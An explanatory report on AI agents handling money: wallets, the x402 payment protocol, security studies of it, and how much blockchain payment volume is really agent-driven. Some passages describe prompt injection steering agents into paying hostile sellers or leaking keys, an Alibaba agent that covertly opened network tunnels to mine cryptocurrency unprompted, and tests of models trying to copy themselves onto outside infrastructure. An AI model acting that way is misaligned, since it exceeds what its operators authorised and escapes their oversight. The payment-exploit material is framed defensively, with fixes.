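# What AI agents can already do with money: earning and managing cryptocurrency, buying computing and directing other agents

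## What does it take for software to act as an economic agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. It can search the web, run code, fill in forms and, if someone gives it a way to pay, spend money. Technology and payment companies have offered ways for agents to pay since about 2024. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists products that let an agent buy through a customer's existing card or bank account, and others that give it cryptocurrency. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, described adoption in April 2026 as early and still limited.

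To earn or spend, software needs a way to take actions as well as write text, and it needs control over money in some form. Engineers can supply both, but software has no legal identity of its own, so people or companies let it use theirs.

### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text, adding likely next words to the text it is given until it stops. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, describes how developers enable a model to act. The model writes specially marked text that encodes a request, such as running a command or opening a file. The surrounding program intercepts the request, runs the matching tool and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The model continues from there and may make another request. The programmer Simon Willison summarized this as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

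An agent under that definition (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*) already has a simple kind of memory, because the earlier steps stay in the text that the model reads. For longer-term memory, developers add tools that store notes and fetch them later. The loop ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

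Finally, software needs credentials, the passwords, access codes and payment keys that let its tools reach anything private. Some bank customers have given the software their own. A bank may then struggle to tell the software from the account holder, according to *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK, October 2026).

Suppose a company tells an agent to buy ten years of daily rainfall records for Kenya and to spend at most $20. The model requests a web search, and the surrounding program returns a list of sellers. The model requests two of the sellers' pages and finds the records priced at $12 and $30. It then asks the payment tool to send $12. The tool, which is ordinary software, holds the credential, compares the amount with the $20 limit and pays. The seller's server sends the file. The model opens it, finds two years missing, and now has to complain to the seller,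 buy the missing years elsewhere or report back to the company.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, which follow a path fixed by code written beforehand, from agents, in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. A trading bot that buys whenever a price falls by 5% spends money without human approval, but it is an older sort of automation because it contains no model that chooses anything.

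The freedom to choose creates two problems. First, a model generates text partly by chance, so the same instruction can lead to different purchases on different days. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that payment systems depend on fixed and reproducible rules. Second, web pages and user instructions reach the model in the same stream of text, so a dishonest seller can plant a sentence on its page that steers the agent into paying the wrong party. This attack is called prompt injection.

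A careful design therefore puts checks around the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose risk-monitoring agent buys a price feed. The agent first checks that the provider is on an approved list and that the fee is below its cap. After paying, it attaches the receipt to its risk report so that an auditor can later see why the agent paid.

### Keys, coins and contracts

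A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update by shared rules without a bank in charge. Anyone can read the entries on a public blockchain. An "on-chain" transaction is one recorded on the blockchain.

A wallet is software that holds a private key, the secret number that authorises spending. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the key is a random number of 256 binary digits. Software computes an address from the key. The address works like an account number and is safe to publish, because nobody can feasibly work out the key from it. To make a payment, the wallet writes a message that names the sending address, the receiving address and the amount, and uses the key to add a digital signature. The computers of the network check that the signature fits the address and that the balance covers the amount. They cannot check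 whether a person or a program signed. The sender cannot reverse a payment, and Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that this applies to an agent's mistaken transfers too.

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep them equal in value to an ordinary currency, typically by holding reserves. The main one for agents is USDC, which is issued by the company Circle and worth one US dollar. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), stablecoins are attractive because they provide a predictable unit of account, which a currency with a fluctuating price cannot. But stablecoins don't free users from central control, because each has a company behind it. Circle and its larger rival, Tether, can freeze coins and do so when sanctions authorities ask.

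Creating a key is free, but every change to the ledger requires a network fee, according to QuickNode, a blockchain infrastructure company. On Ethereum, users pay the fee in ether, the blockchain's own currency, so a new wallet with 12 USDC and no ether normally cannot send the USDC. Some services pay the fee themselves, including services for x402, a protocol that lets software pay in stablecoin as part of an ordinary web request.

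A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. It might hold a buyer's $12 until a delivery condition is met, or block withdrawals above $20 a day. In most cases nobody, including the author, can change the code after publication. This makes a contract useful for restraining an agent, but Gong points out that although it can enforce a spending cap, it cannot determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent or whether the data the agent bought were any good.

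### Why software can open a wallet but not a bank account

A program can open a cryptocurrency wallet by picking a random number to use as the private key. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys, so two programs that each pick one at random will in practice never pick the same one. This means no office has to issue keys, so no one checks the identity of whoever opens a wallet. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, states that anyone who has the private key controls such an account.

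A bank account begins with a legal relationship. In the United States, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, as well as an individual's date of birth. For American customers, the identification number is a taxpayer number. The bank must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Such checks are called "know your customer", or KYC.

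The definition of a customer is a more basic obstacle to software opening a bank account than its lack of a date of birth. The US bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, defines a customer as a person who opens an account, and counts companies, partnerships and trusts as persons. When an individual opens an account for something that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the bank must identify the individual. When a representative opens an account for another person, the bank must identify that other person. If a program filled in the form in either case, the bank would still look for the human being or organisation behind it.

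Software can operate an account that belongs to somebody else. Gong separates the legal principal, who remains responsible, from the operational actor, which may be an agent. Similarly, according to Davidovic and Tourpe, most payment regimes require that a payment order trace back to the account holder or a legally recognised agent, in the legal sense of an authorised representative. Each bank decides whether to allow the arrangement. IBTimes UK reported that Morgan Stanley has blocked outside AI agents from its platforms, while Citi allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers.

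Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Agents May Soon Outnumber Humans In Payments* that agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Coinbase sells wallets for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He is right that an agent can't open a bank account in its own name, but "own" is too strong. A program that holds a wallet's key controls the coins, but it can't legally own them because software is not a legal person.

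A new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it its first coins, which someone usually bought earlier with ordinary money. Regulators have concentrated identity checks (KYC) on the exchanges that convert between ordinary money and coins, known as on-ramps and off-ramps. Allen and colleagues recount that 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treats exchangers of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Companies that keep customers' private keys for them often face identity rules too. Outside these exchanges and companies, a program that holds its own key can receive and send coins without showing identification to anyone. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges enforce their checks poorly, so coins can sometimes be bought or sold there without proper identification.

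Governments require these checks because of financial crime, which includes fraud (obtaining money by deception), theft, money laundering, and sanctions evasion (dealing with people, firms or countries in breach of a government's ban). Investigators usually divide laundering, which makes criminal proceeds look lawful, into three stages. In placement, the criminal brings the money into the financial system, for instance by depositing cash. In layering, the criminal moves it repeatedly to hide where it came from. In integration, the money returns as apparently honest wealth, such as a house or a company's revenue. A thief who steals cryptocurrency can skip most of the first stage because the stolen funds are already on-chain. The thief can then layer them by moving them from wallet to wallet without a KYC check, though anyone can follow the transfers between the unnamed addresses. To turn the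 proceeds into ordinary money, the thief usually has to go through an off-ramp.

### Earning, spending, computing and delegating

Economic activity by agents involves four capabilities. In each, an agent may make real decisions while depending on things a person or company provides.

| Capability | What the agent can decide | What a person or company usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | What to offer, to whom and at what price; which trades to make | Seller accounts, starting money or stock, a legal party to the sale |
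| Holding and spending | What to buy, when and from whom; which coins to keep | The first funds, spending limits, any card or bank account |
| Obtaining computing | Which models and servers to rent, and for how long | The cloud account, its payment method, proof of identity |
| Delegating | How to split a task, and what each helper should do | The software that starts helpers, the overall budget, responsibility for the result |

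Claims about what an agent achieved often leave out what other people supplied. The best-known early case is Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency named GOAT. Marino and Juels report that this promotion raised the value of the agent's holding to more than $1 million. But the agent had received a wallet that already contained the tokens, and the price depended on other people wanting to buy them. The agent contributed publicity, which is a real economic skill but a much narrower one than building a fortune from nothing.

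The same dependence appears in computing. An agent has to pay for a server to run on and a model to call. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models could start machines at cloud providers and write self-replicating programs, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves to outside infrastructure. Identity verification was a particular obstacle. More capable models will do better at the technical steps, but that will not give them a legal identity.

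In delegation, one model breaks up a task, passes the parts to other models and combines their results. An agent that another agent starts and instructs is a sub-agent. Gong notes that each added link, whether a sub-agent, a data provider or a wallet operator, makes it harder to show that every step stayed within what the principal authorised. A self-funding agent would be one that could combine earning, spending and computing well enough to pay for its own model calls and servers.

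### What counts as evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how far agents have come, and public discussion often mixes them up.

Product announcements are the most plentiful evidence. In February 2026 Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, which let users equip an agent to spend, earn and trade, with caps on each session and controls on the size of each transaction. Such an announcement shows that a company permits something and has built the means for it, but not whether many agents use the product or use it well. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Coinbase also said that x402 had handled more than 50 million transactions, but that count doesn't separate transactions that began with a language model's decision from those that began with a fixed script. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, lists the domains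 in which people deploy them among the basic questions that still lack a clear answer.

A controlled test can measure skill, because the researcher gives every model the same task, knows what help it had and can repeat the test. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put 36 models through 9,000 scenarios involving money. Wu reports that the models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and Bitcoin as a long-term store of value in 79%. These results are evidence of the models' stated preferences, but they don't establish how the models would behave with a funded wallet, a deadline and a dishonest seller. They also may not hold for the next generation of models.

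Real deployments involve real money, customers and sometimes thieves, so a profit or loss means more than a test score. But nobody can rerun a deployment under the same conditions, outsiders rarely see how often a person stepped in, and a single success may be luck. Good totals would help, but Wu finds that the data for measuring agent activity on blockchains barely exist.

Incidents prove that a particular failure can happen. According to Marino and Juels, an agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. They also describe an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, behaviour that a planned test could easily miss. Neither case gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the tips that arrived in the right amount or the agents that never tried to mine. Some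 reports do not even show harm. When US banks restricted outside agents in October 2026, the press described agents that had telephoned call centres or seemed to act beyond their instructions, but IBTimes UK noted that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

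## How does an AI agent pay for something?

An agent with a funded wallet can send coins to any address, but to buy something this way it has to find out the price and the seller's address, and the seller has to work out which request the money was for. The x402 protocol handles both within the ordinary exchange of messages between a program and a web server. Its name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which was reserved in the 1990s and rarely used by websites. Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, and a separate body, the x402 Foundation, now governs it. The foundation had 40 members, including Google, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, when the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in July 2026.

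### A one-cent purchase, step by step

Suppose a company's agent needs yesterday's rainfall in Nairobi, and a weather service sells it for one cent a query. The purchase follows the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 Works*:

1. The agent's software requests the data from the weather service's server, as it would request any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable quote, which lists the price, the coin, the blockchain, the seller's address and the time allowed for payment. In a sample quote from Fireblocks, a wallet infrastructure company, the amount is "10000". Programs count USDC in millionths of a dollar, so this is one cent.
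3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move 10,000 units to the seller's address. The software then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the amount, the recipient, the time limits and the payer's balance. If everything is in order, the server prepares the data.
5. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and waits for confirmation.
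6. The server sends the rainfall data, along with the details of the settlement.

The authorisation in the third step usually follows a standard called EIP-3009, which USDC supports on Ethereum and on compatible blockchains such as Coinbase's Base. The standard separates permission to move money from the act of moving it. The payer signs a message with six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times the message is valid, and a nonce (a number used only once). *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a sample message that is valid for 106 seconds.

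Signing the message is free and doesn't change anything on the blockchain. The money moves only when someone submits the message to the USDC contract, the program that keeps the balances. The contract checks the signature and the times, transfers the money and records the nonce, so the same message cannot move money twice. Because the facilitator submits the message and pays the fee, the agent's wallet needs no ether.

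The facilitator never holds the buyer's money. It cannot raise the price or redirect the payment, because changing any signed field would invalidate the signature. But the seller relies on it to confirm whether a payment went through, and Wang and colleagues note that a dishonest facilitator could misreport this.

### What a one-cent payment costs

An American business that takes a card payment online typically pays a fixed fee of about 30 cents plus roughly 3% of the price. On a one-cent sale, the fixed fee alone is 30 times the revenue. Websites have therefore sold cheap data through subscriptions or prepaid accounts, which require the buyer to sign up first.

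Coinbase charges sellers nothing for their first 1,000 on-chain facilitator transactions each month and $0.001 for each one after that. PayAI, another large facilitator, charges the same fee after 10,000 free settlements, according to its *Facilitator Pricing*. If the weather service sold 100,000 queries in a month, it would take in $1,000 and pay Coinbase $99. Taking a separate card payment for each query would cost it $30,000 in fixed fees.

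The low price may partly reflect a subsidy. Wang and colleagues found that 91.5 million successful x402 settlements on Base, mostly from late 2025, incurred about $145,400 in network fees, or about $0.0016 each. Either facilitator charges only $0.001. Unless their costs have fallen since, these companies lose money on a typical payment.

For even smaller purchases, a fee of a tenth of a cent is too high, so x402 has a batch scheme. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes how the buyer deposits money once in a smart contract and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers in one transaction. Another scheme, "upto", is for purchases whose cost isn't known in advance, such as a long answer from an AI model. The buyer authorises a maximum, and the seller charges for what the buyer used.

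### Where a human may approve the payment

In the rainfall example, the company is the payer because its money leaves the wallet. It is also the operator, the party that deploys the agent, funds it and sets its limits. With a consumer's shopping agent, the consumer may be the payer and a technology company the operator. The seller and the facilitator deal only with a signature and an address, and x402 gives them no way to tell whether a person approved the purchase.

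None of the six steps requires a human. An operator can set the software to wait for a person's approval before the wallet signs, perhaps only above a certain price. Checking after the wallet signs is of little use because the payment settles in seconds. Many operators will not want to require approval for a one-cent query, since a few seconds of an employee's time cost more than the data.

Facilitators can refuse payments for reasons of their own. Coinbase screens addresses and declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk ones. But Circle describes facilitators as optional, and a seller with the technical skill can submit authorisations to the blockchain without one.

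### Wallets built for agents

If nobody approves each payment, the wallet has to limit the losses when an agent makes a mistake or someone uses a web page to trick it. The first design choice is who holds the private key. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, an attacker might use prompt injection to get the agent to reveal it, and could then empty the wallet.

With Agentic Wallets, Coinbase keeps the key in its own protected systems and the agent requests signatures. A tricked agent can still waste money up to the session cap, but it can't give away the key because it never has access to it. However, the user depends on Coinbase to guard the key and keep the service running.

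Another option is to put the limit in a smart contract, as Mohammadkhani and colleagues assume for buyers' agents. The limit then holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent's software.

Developers can also add limits in ordinary software. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) presents an add-on for Coinbase's x402 software that checks each payment before the wallet signs it. The add-on enforces a maximum for each payment, for any 24-hour period and for each website. It also removes personal details, such as names and email addresses, from the purchase description sent to the seller and the facilitator. These checks cover only payments that go through the add-on, so an agent that can reach the key by another route can bypass them.

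Any spending limit still lets small frauds through. A wallet limited to $1 per payment and $20 per day will block a fraudulent bill for $500, but it will pay 2,000 fraudulent bills of one cent in a day. A list of permitted recipients is stricter because it blocks payments of any size to anyone else.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) simulated a catalogue of x402 sellers and added one hostile seller in each of 12 categories, with a description written to appeal to language models. Three models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose sellers for 15 queries in each category. They picked the hostile seller about 70% of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool, and real catalogues may rank sellers differently. But those payments could all have had valid signatures and amounts within the limit. A list of approved sellers would have blocked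 them, though it would also have stopped the agent from buying from an honest seller it had just discovered.

### What the other payment systems add

An x402 signature proves that whoever controls a wallet authorised a payment of a specific amount to a specific address, but not that the user wanted the purchase or that the seller delivered. Settlement is final, so a refund requires the seller to send the money back.

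Card networks developed ways to handle these problems over decades. Wang and colleagues compare the facilitator's check to a card authorisation, in which the bank that issued the card approves the purchase and places a hold on the customer's credit, and the merchant collects the money later. The facilitator's check, however, doesn't reserve any money. If the goods never arrive, a card customer can dispute the charge, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback, which x402 doesn't offer.

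Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, provides evidence of what the user wanted. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe its three signed records, called mandates. An intent mandate states the user's goal and spending cap, a cart mandate records what the agent selected, and a payment mandate records the charge. Suppose a user signs a request for running shoes under $120 and the agent buys boots for $300. The mandates would show that the agent, not the user, had departed from the request. AP2 leaves the transfer of money to another system, so that system's rules largely determine who can recover the $300. Mohammadkhani and colleagues also cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found that someone could reuse a mandate outside its original context unless the software tied it to that context.

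The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the messages an agent and a merchant exchange to complete a checkout, so a customer can buy something inside a chat. A conventional payment processor then authorises the payment, collects it and handles refunds. The merchant learns what the customer ordered and that the processor approved the payment. The card's usual dispute rules apply.

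Stripe also developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with the blockchain company Tempo. Like x402, MPP uses the 402 code to negotiate payment, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026). MPP accepts both cards and stablecoins, so a buyer's protection depends on which the agent uses.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check that a visiting program is a recognised shopping agent and not a hostile bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents substitute card credentials, and the company now has a version for payments between machines. Both companies' schemes keep the purchase inside the card system, with its identity checks and chargebacks.

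| System | What it mainly proves | Who loses if the seller never delivers |
|---|---|---|
| x402, fixed price | A wallet authorised this amount for this address | The buyer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
| AP2 | The user's instructions and the agent's selection | Depends on the payment method used with it |
| ACP | The order, and the processor's approval of the payment | Usually the merchant, after a refund or chargeback |
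| MPP | A payment for a particular web request | The buyer if paying in stablecoin; usually the merchant if by card |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A recognised agent is using a customer's card | Usually the merchant, after a chargeback |

Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (April 2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing to carry payments between machines, though some of the same companies back competing standards. Stripe helped create both ACP and MPP and is a leading member of the x402 Foundation, which Visa, Mastercard and Google have also joined. The foundation plans for x402 to carry card payments too, so x402 payments may not always settle in stablecoin.

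For larger stablecoin purchases, developers have begun to build a blockchain version of the hold that card systems place on a buyer's money. Coinbase and Shopify published a smart contract that does this, the Commerce Payments Protocol, in 2025. If an agent books a $200 hotel room, the contract holds the $200 until the company running the payment service, called the operator, releases it to the hotel. If the deadline passes first, the buyer can take the money back without the operator's help. Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for a blockchain company, propose rules to match that deadline to the hotel's own, so that the hotel never confirms a room against money the buyer can reclaim. They have not yet measured the design in use. The design also lets the operator release the money before the hotel has confirmed the room, which would leave the buyer to seek a refund.

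### Service without payment

Three groups of researchers examined x402's security in 2026 and found two ways that payment and delivery can fail to match. In the first, the buyer gets the service without paying. The facilitator checks the payer's balance and the nonce but reserves neither, so several requests with the same authorisation can all pass the check before the first one settles. The blockchain will accept only one payment, but a server that doesn't wait for settlement may already have answered every request.

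Li and colleagues tested this on a live server that used a blockchain test network, where the coins have no value. They sent 1,000 copies of one paid request at once. In the worst round, the server delivered 248 responses, but the blockchain recorded only one payment of $0.001.

Ling and colleagues tried a smaller version with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and their own shop so that no outsider would lose anything. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, and in 6% of the rounds the shop delivered twice for one payment. The result is much milder, but it shows that the problem can occur outside test networks.

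In the sequence Coinbase documents, the server delivers the product only after settlement, but some software does not follow this sequence. Wang and colleagues found that a version of Coinbase's official toolkit for Flask, a popular framework for building websites, released the product after the check even if settlement later failed.

The "upto" scheme leaves sellers more exposed to underpayment, because they often do the work and deliver the result before anyone knows the price. Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service run on software from the company Thirdweb, with an authorised maximum of one cent. The service delivered answers worth about 4.7 cents but collected about a tenth of a cent. Each request passed the server's check because the remaining allowance looked sufficient at that moment.

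Another weakness is that the signed message specifies the seller and the amount but not the product. In all 100 of Ling and colleagues' trials, a payment for one item also worked for a different item at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so this matters mainly when the second item is restricted or scarce. Of the 868 websites in Coinbase's public catalogue, 331 listed groups of items at identical prices and so might be vulnerable, but Ling and colleagues did not try to exploit them.

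Ling and colleagues also prove a limit on the pricing of AI answers, which applies even when every payment settles. Many models do hidden reasoning before they answer, and the seller pays for that computing. Suppose two answers look the same to the buyer, but one cost the seller 1 cent and the other 16 cents. A seller who sets prices by the visible answer alone must charge the same for both. At 1 cent, the seller loses 15 cents on the second answer, and at 16 cents, the buyer pays 16 times what the first cost to produce. The best compromise is the square root of 1 × 16, or 4 cents, which is four times the cost of the first answer and a quarter of the cost of the second. The seller can improve on this only if the price can also depend on the hidden work.

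### Payment without service

In the opposite failure, the buyer is charged but receives nothing. Under EIP-3009 as x402 uses it, anyone who sees a signed authorisation can submit it, including an intermediary that handles web traffic for the seller. The money still goes to the seller, but the nonce is now used up. When the seller's facilitator submits the same authorisation, the blockchain rejects it, and the server treats the payment as failed. Li and colleagues produced this failure on a live test-network server, where the payer lost a hundredth of a cent in test money and received another demand for payment.

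An outsider gains nothing directly from this, so it is more useful for disruption than for theft. It can also happen by accident. Ling and colleagues describe a facilitator that stops waiting and reports failure while the transaction is still pending. If the blockchain then confirms the transaction, the seller has the money but no record that the buyer paid. A dishonest seller can also cheat without any technical trick, by accepting the payment and sending nothing.

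### How common the flaws are, and how to fix them

The largest survey is by Wang and colleagues, who tested 15 live facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. Acting as both buyer and seller, they sent altered payment messages that a correct facilitator should reject, then compared the replies with the blockchain's records. Every facilitator broke at least one of their eight security rules. They counted 31 vulnerabilities, but many are based on strong warning signs rather than completed attacks, because the researchers avoided harming real businesses. They confirmed from start to finish two cases in which a buyer could get a service without paying, and rated ten more as high risk. They also found that an attacker could have made one large facilitator give away its own funds.

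None of the three studies establishes how often criminals exploit these flaws. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 2% of attempted settlements on Base failed, and in more than half of those, someone had already used or cancelled the authorisation. These failures could be attempts to get free service, but harmless software that retries a request would produce them too. Most unpaid deliveries leave no trace on the blockchain because they happen on the seller's server.

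Sellers can fix much of the first problem themselves. Li and colleagues recommend that a server record each authorisation as used, in one indivisible step, before it releases anything. This stopped the duplicate deliveries in their tests. The server should also instruct intermediaries not to store paid responses. Without that instruction, one common web server program gave a stored copy of the purchased content to all 1,000 non-paying visitors in their test.

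Waiting longer for the blockchain to confirm a payment is also safer, but slower. Li and colleagues suggest waiting for 3 blocks on Base for purchases under $1 and 12 blocks for those over $10. In their tests, the typical delay was 6 seconds for 3 blocks and 25 seconds for 12. Their evidence that waiting helps is weaker than their evidence for the other fixes. They assumed that the blockchain would reverse up to 5% of recent payments and found that a server that didn't wait went unpaid about 5% of the time, which mostly restates the assumption. They saw no such reversals on the public test network.

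Other fixes would change what the wallet signs. Proposals by Li and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues would add the requested product to the signed message, so that a payment for one item could not buy another. Li and colleagues would also name the facilitator in the message and have the contract reject the authorisation if anyone else submitted it. This would prevent an intermediary from using the authorisation first, but wallets, sellers and facilitators would all have to adopt the new format.

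For "upto" payments, the seller can lock the buyer's maximum in a contract before starting work, or collect small instalments as the answer is produced. Ling and colleagues built a version with instalments, session limits and prices that account for hidden reasoning. None of 500 attacks on it succeeded, and it added 28 milliseconds to a request that typically took a second.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings privately to 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026. By February 6, Coinbase, PayAI and a smaller facilitator, Mogami, had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them. More than 93% of sellers in the study's payment data used only one facilitator, so sellers depend heavily on such fixes.

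## How much of this money is really moved by agents?

Agents' spending is hard to measure from blockchain records, which contain little more than signatures and addresses. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, has counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the figure that October as evidence of a rapidly maturing market. In mid-2025 the count was about 1,500, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The payments did take place, but most seem to have moved money within linked groups of wallets, and only a small part of the rest looks like the work of AI agents.

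### Why a script and an agent leave the same record

Suppose two companies each buy the one-cent rainfall data every morning. One uses an agent that compares several sellers and decides whether the data are worth buying, while the other uses a ten-line script that a programmer scheduled for six o'clock. For both purchases, the blockchain records the two addresses, the amount and the time. It doesn't record that a model was involved in one of them, because the model ran on a server elsewhere. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, adds that load tests and people paying themselves produce the same kind of record.

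The usual methods for spotting fake trading don't help much with agents' payments. On a cryptocurrency exchange, analysts are suspicious of accounts that trade around the clock in identical amounts, but a genuine agent buying a fixed-price service may also pay identical amounts around the clock. Analysts also look for many wallets funded from one source, but a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from a single account.

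*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied mainly on a different test: whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. Shengchen Ling was the lead author of both this paper and the x402 security study *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

The researchers examined x402 on Base for 280 days, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. No transaction carries an x402 label, so they counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million. The total depends heavily on which transfers are counted. It would have been $772 million if they had included authorised transfers submitted by anyone, and $42.3 billion if they had counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an authorisation.

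They then worked out who was paying. The facilitator's address appears as the sender of each transaction, so they identified the payer from the signature instead. They found 491,587 paying addresses and grouped those that seemed to belong to the same operator. The researchers linked two addresses if both had received their first money from the same source and that source dealt almost entirely with one operator's wallets. They also linked addresses that shared an improbable pattern, such as a whole batch with the same ending. They did not link wallets merely because an exchange had funded them, since an exchange's customers may have nothing else in common.

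The 112 busiest paying wallets made just over half of the settlements. When the researchers grouped the wallets by operator, three operators accounted for more than half. The researchers then sorted every settlement into one of three classes.

| Class | What the records show | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
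| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Most of the payments classed as fictitious came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group belongs to a payment service called lnpay. One source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single lnpay address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the original source, for a net cost of $6,917.

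Ling and colleagues don't accuse the operators of internal groups of faking anything. A company that manages agents' wallets might use such transfers to track what its real customers consume. Even then, the transfers would be internal bookkeeping, and counting each one as a sale would greatly overstate the number of purchases. The evidence is weaker for some groups than for others. But even if every group identified by only one kind of evidence were really a set of unrelated buyers, the fictitious and internal classes together would still make up 72% of settlements, down from 85%.

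The unattributed class may not be genuine either. The researchers asked seven people to judge 500 wallets by their behaviour, then trained statistical models on the answers. The models classed 88% of the 457,400 payers in this class as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because real agents also act like machines and the judges may have mistaken them for fake customers.

### How much of the money could be independent?

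The researchers put the value of independent trade between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure is everything they couldn't show to be fictitious, including all the internal payments.

Both figures are only rough limits on real sales. The true amount could be below $187,861, because some catalogued sellers may have bought from themselves through wallets that the researchers failed to link. It could also be well above that, because many legitimate sellers may not appear in the catalogue. The $12.8 million in unattributed payments is a more useful ceiling than $20.26 million for trade between separate parties, because it excludes payments within linked groups.

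Wallets in the fictitious and internal classes mostly paid at a steady rate around the clock, while wallets that bought from catalogued services outside these classes had a strong daily rhythm. This suggests that the timing of many of the more credible purchases depended on people's working hours, perhaps because a person had just given an agent a task or started a program. Constant activity is therefore not a reliable sign of a real autonomous agent.

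Most sellers earned almost nothing. The catalogue had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but only 811 distinct recipient addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. Two sellers had posted 77% of all listings and earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, just over half still replied with a request for payment.

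### What made the count rise

The first big surge came in October 2025 with PING, a joke cryptocurrency. Buyers sent a small amount of USDC through x402 and received newly created PING tokens. DL News reported at the time that crypto use was booming among AI agents, citing 957,000 transactions in a week, a rise of more than 4,300%. But anyone hoping the tokens would gain value had a reason to buy them, with or without an agent. Chainalysis later described much of the early surge as speculation, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

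The number of payments then grew while the number of payers fell. Ling and colleagues found 175,234 paying wallets in October, 118,764 in November and 46,791 in December. The average wallet made 23 payments in October and 920 in December. November, when the three wallets were paying themselves, had 64.3 million settlements, nearly half the total for the 280 days.

Operators had a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings list services by number of transactions and promoters of some tokens point to high payment counts. Doing so cost them little, since facilitators paid the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. They based this figure on 39 transactions, mostly as a rough guide, and give a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A broader sample of 612 transactions, spread across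 facilitators and months, gives a cost of $142,996, which is probably the better estimate.

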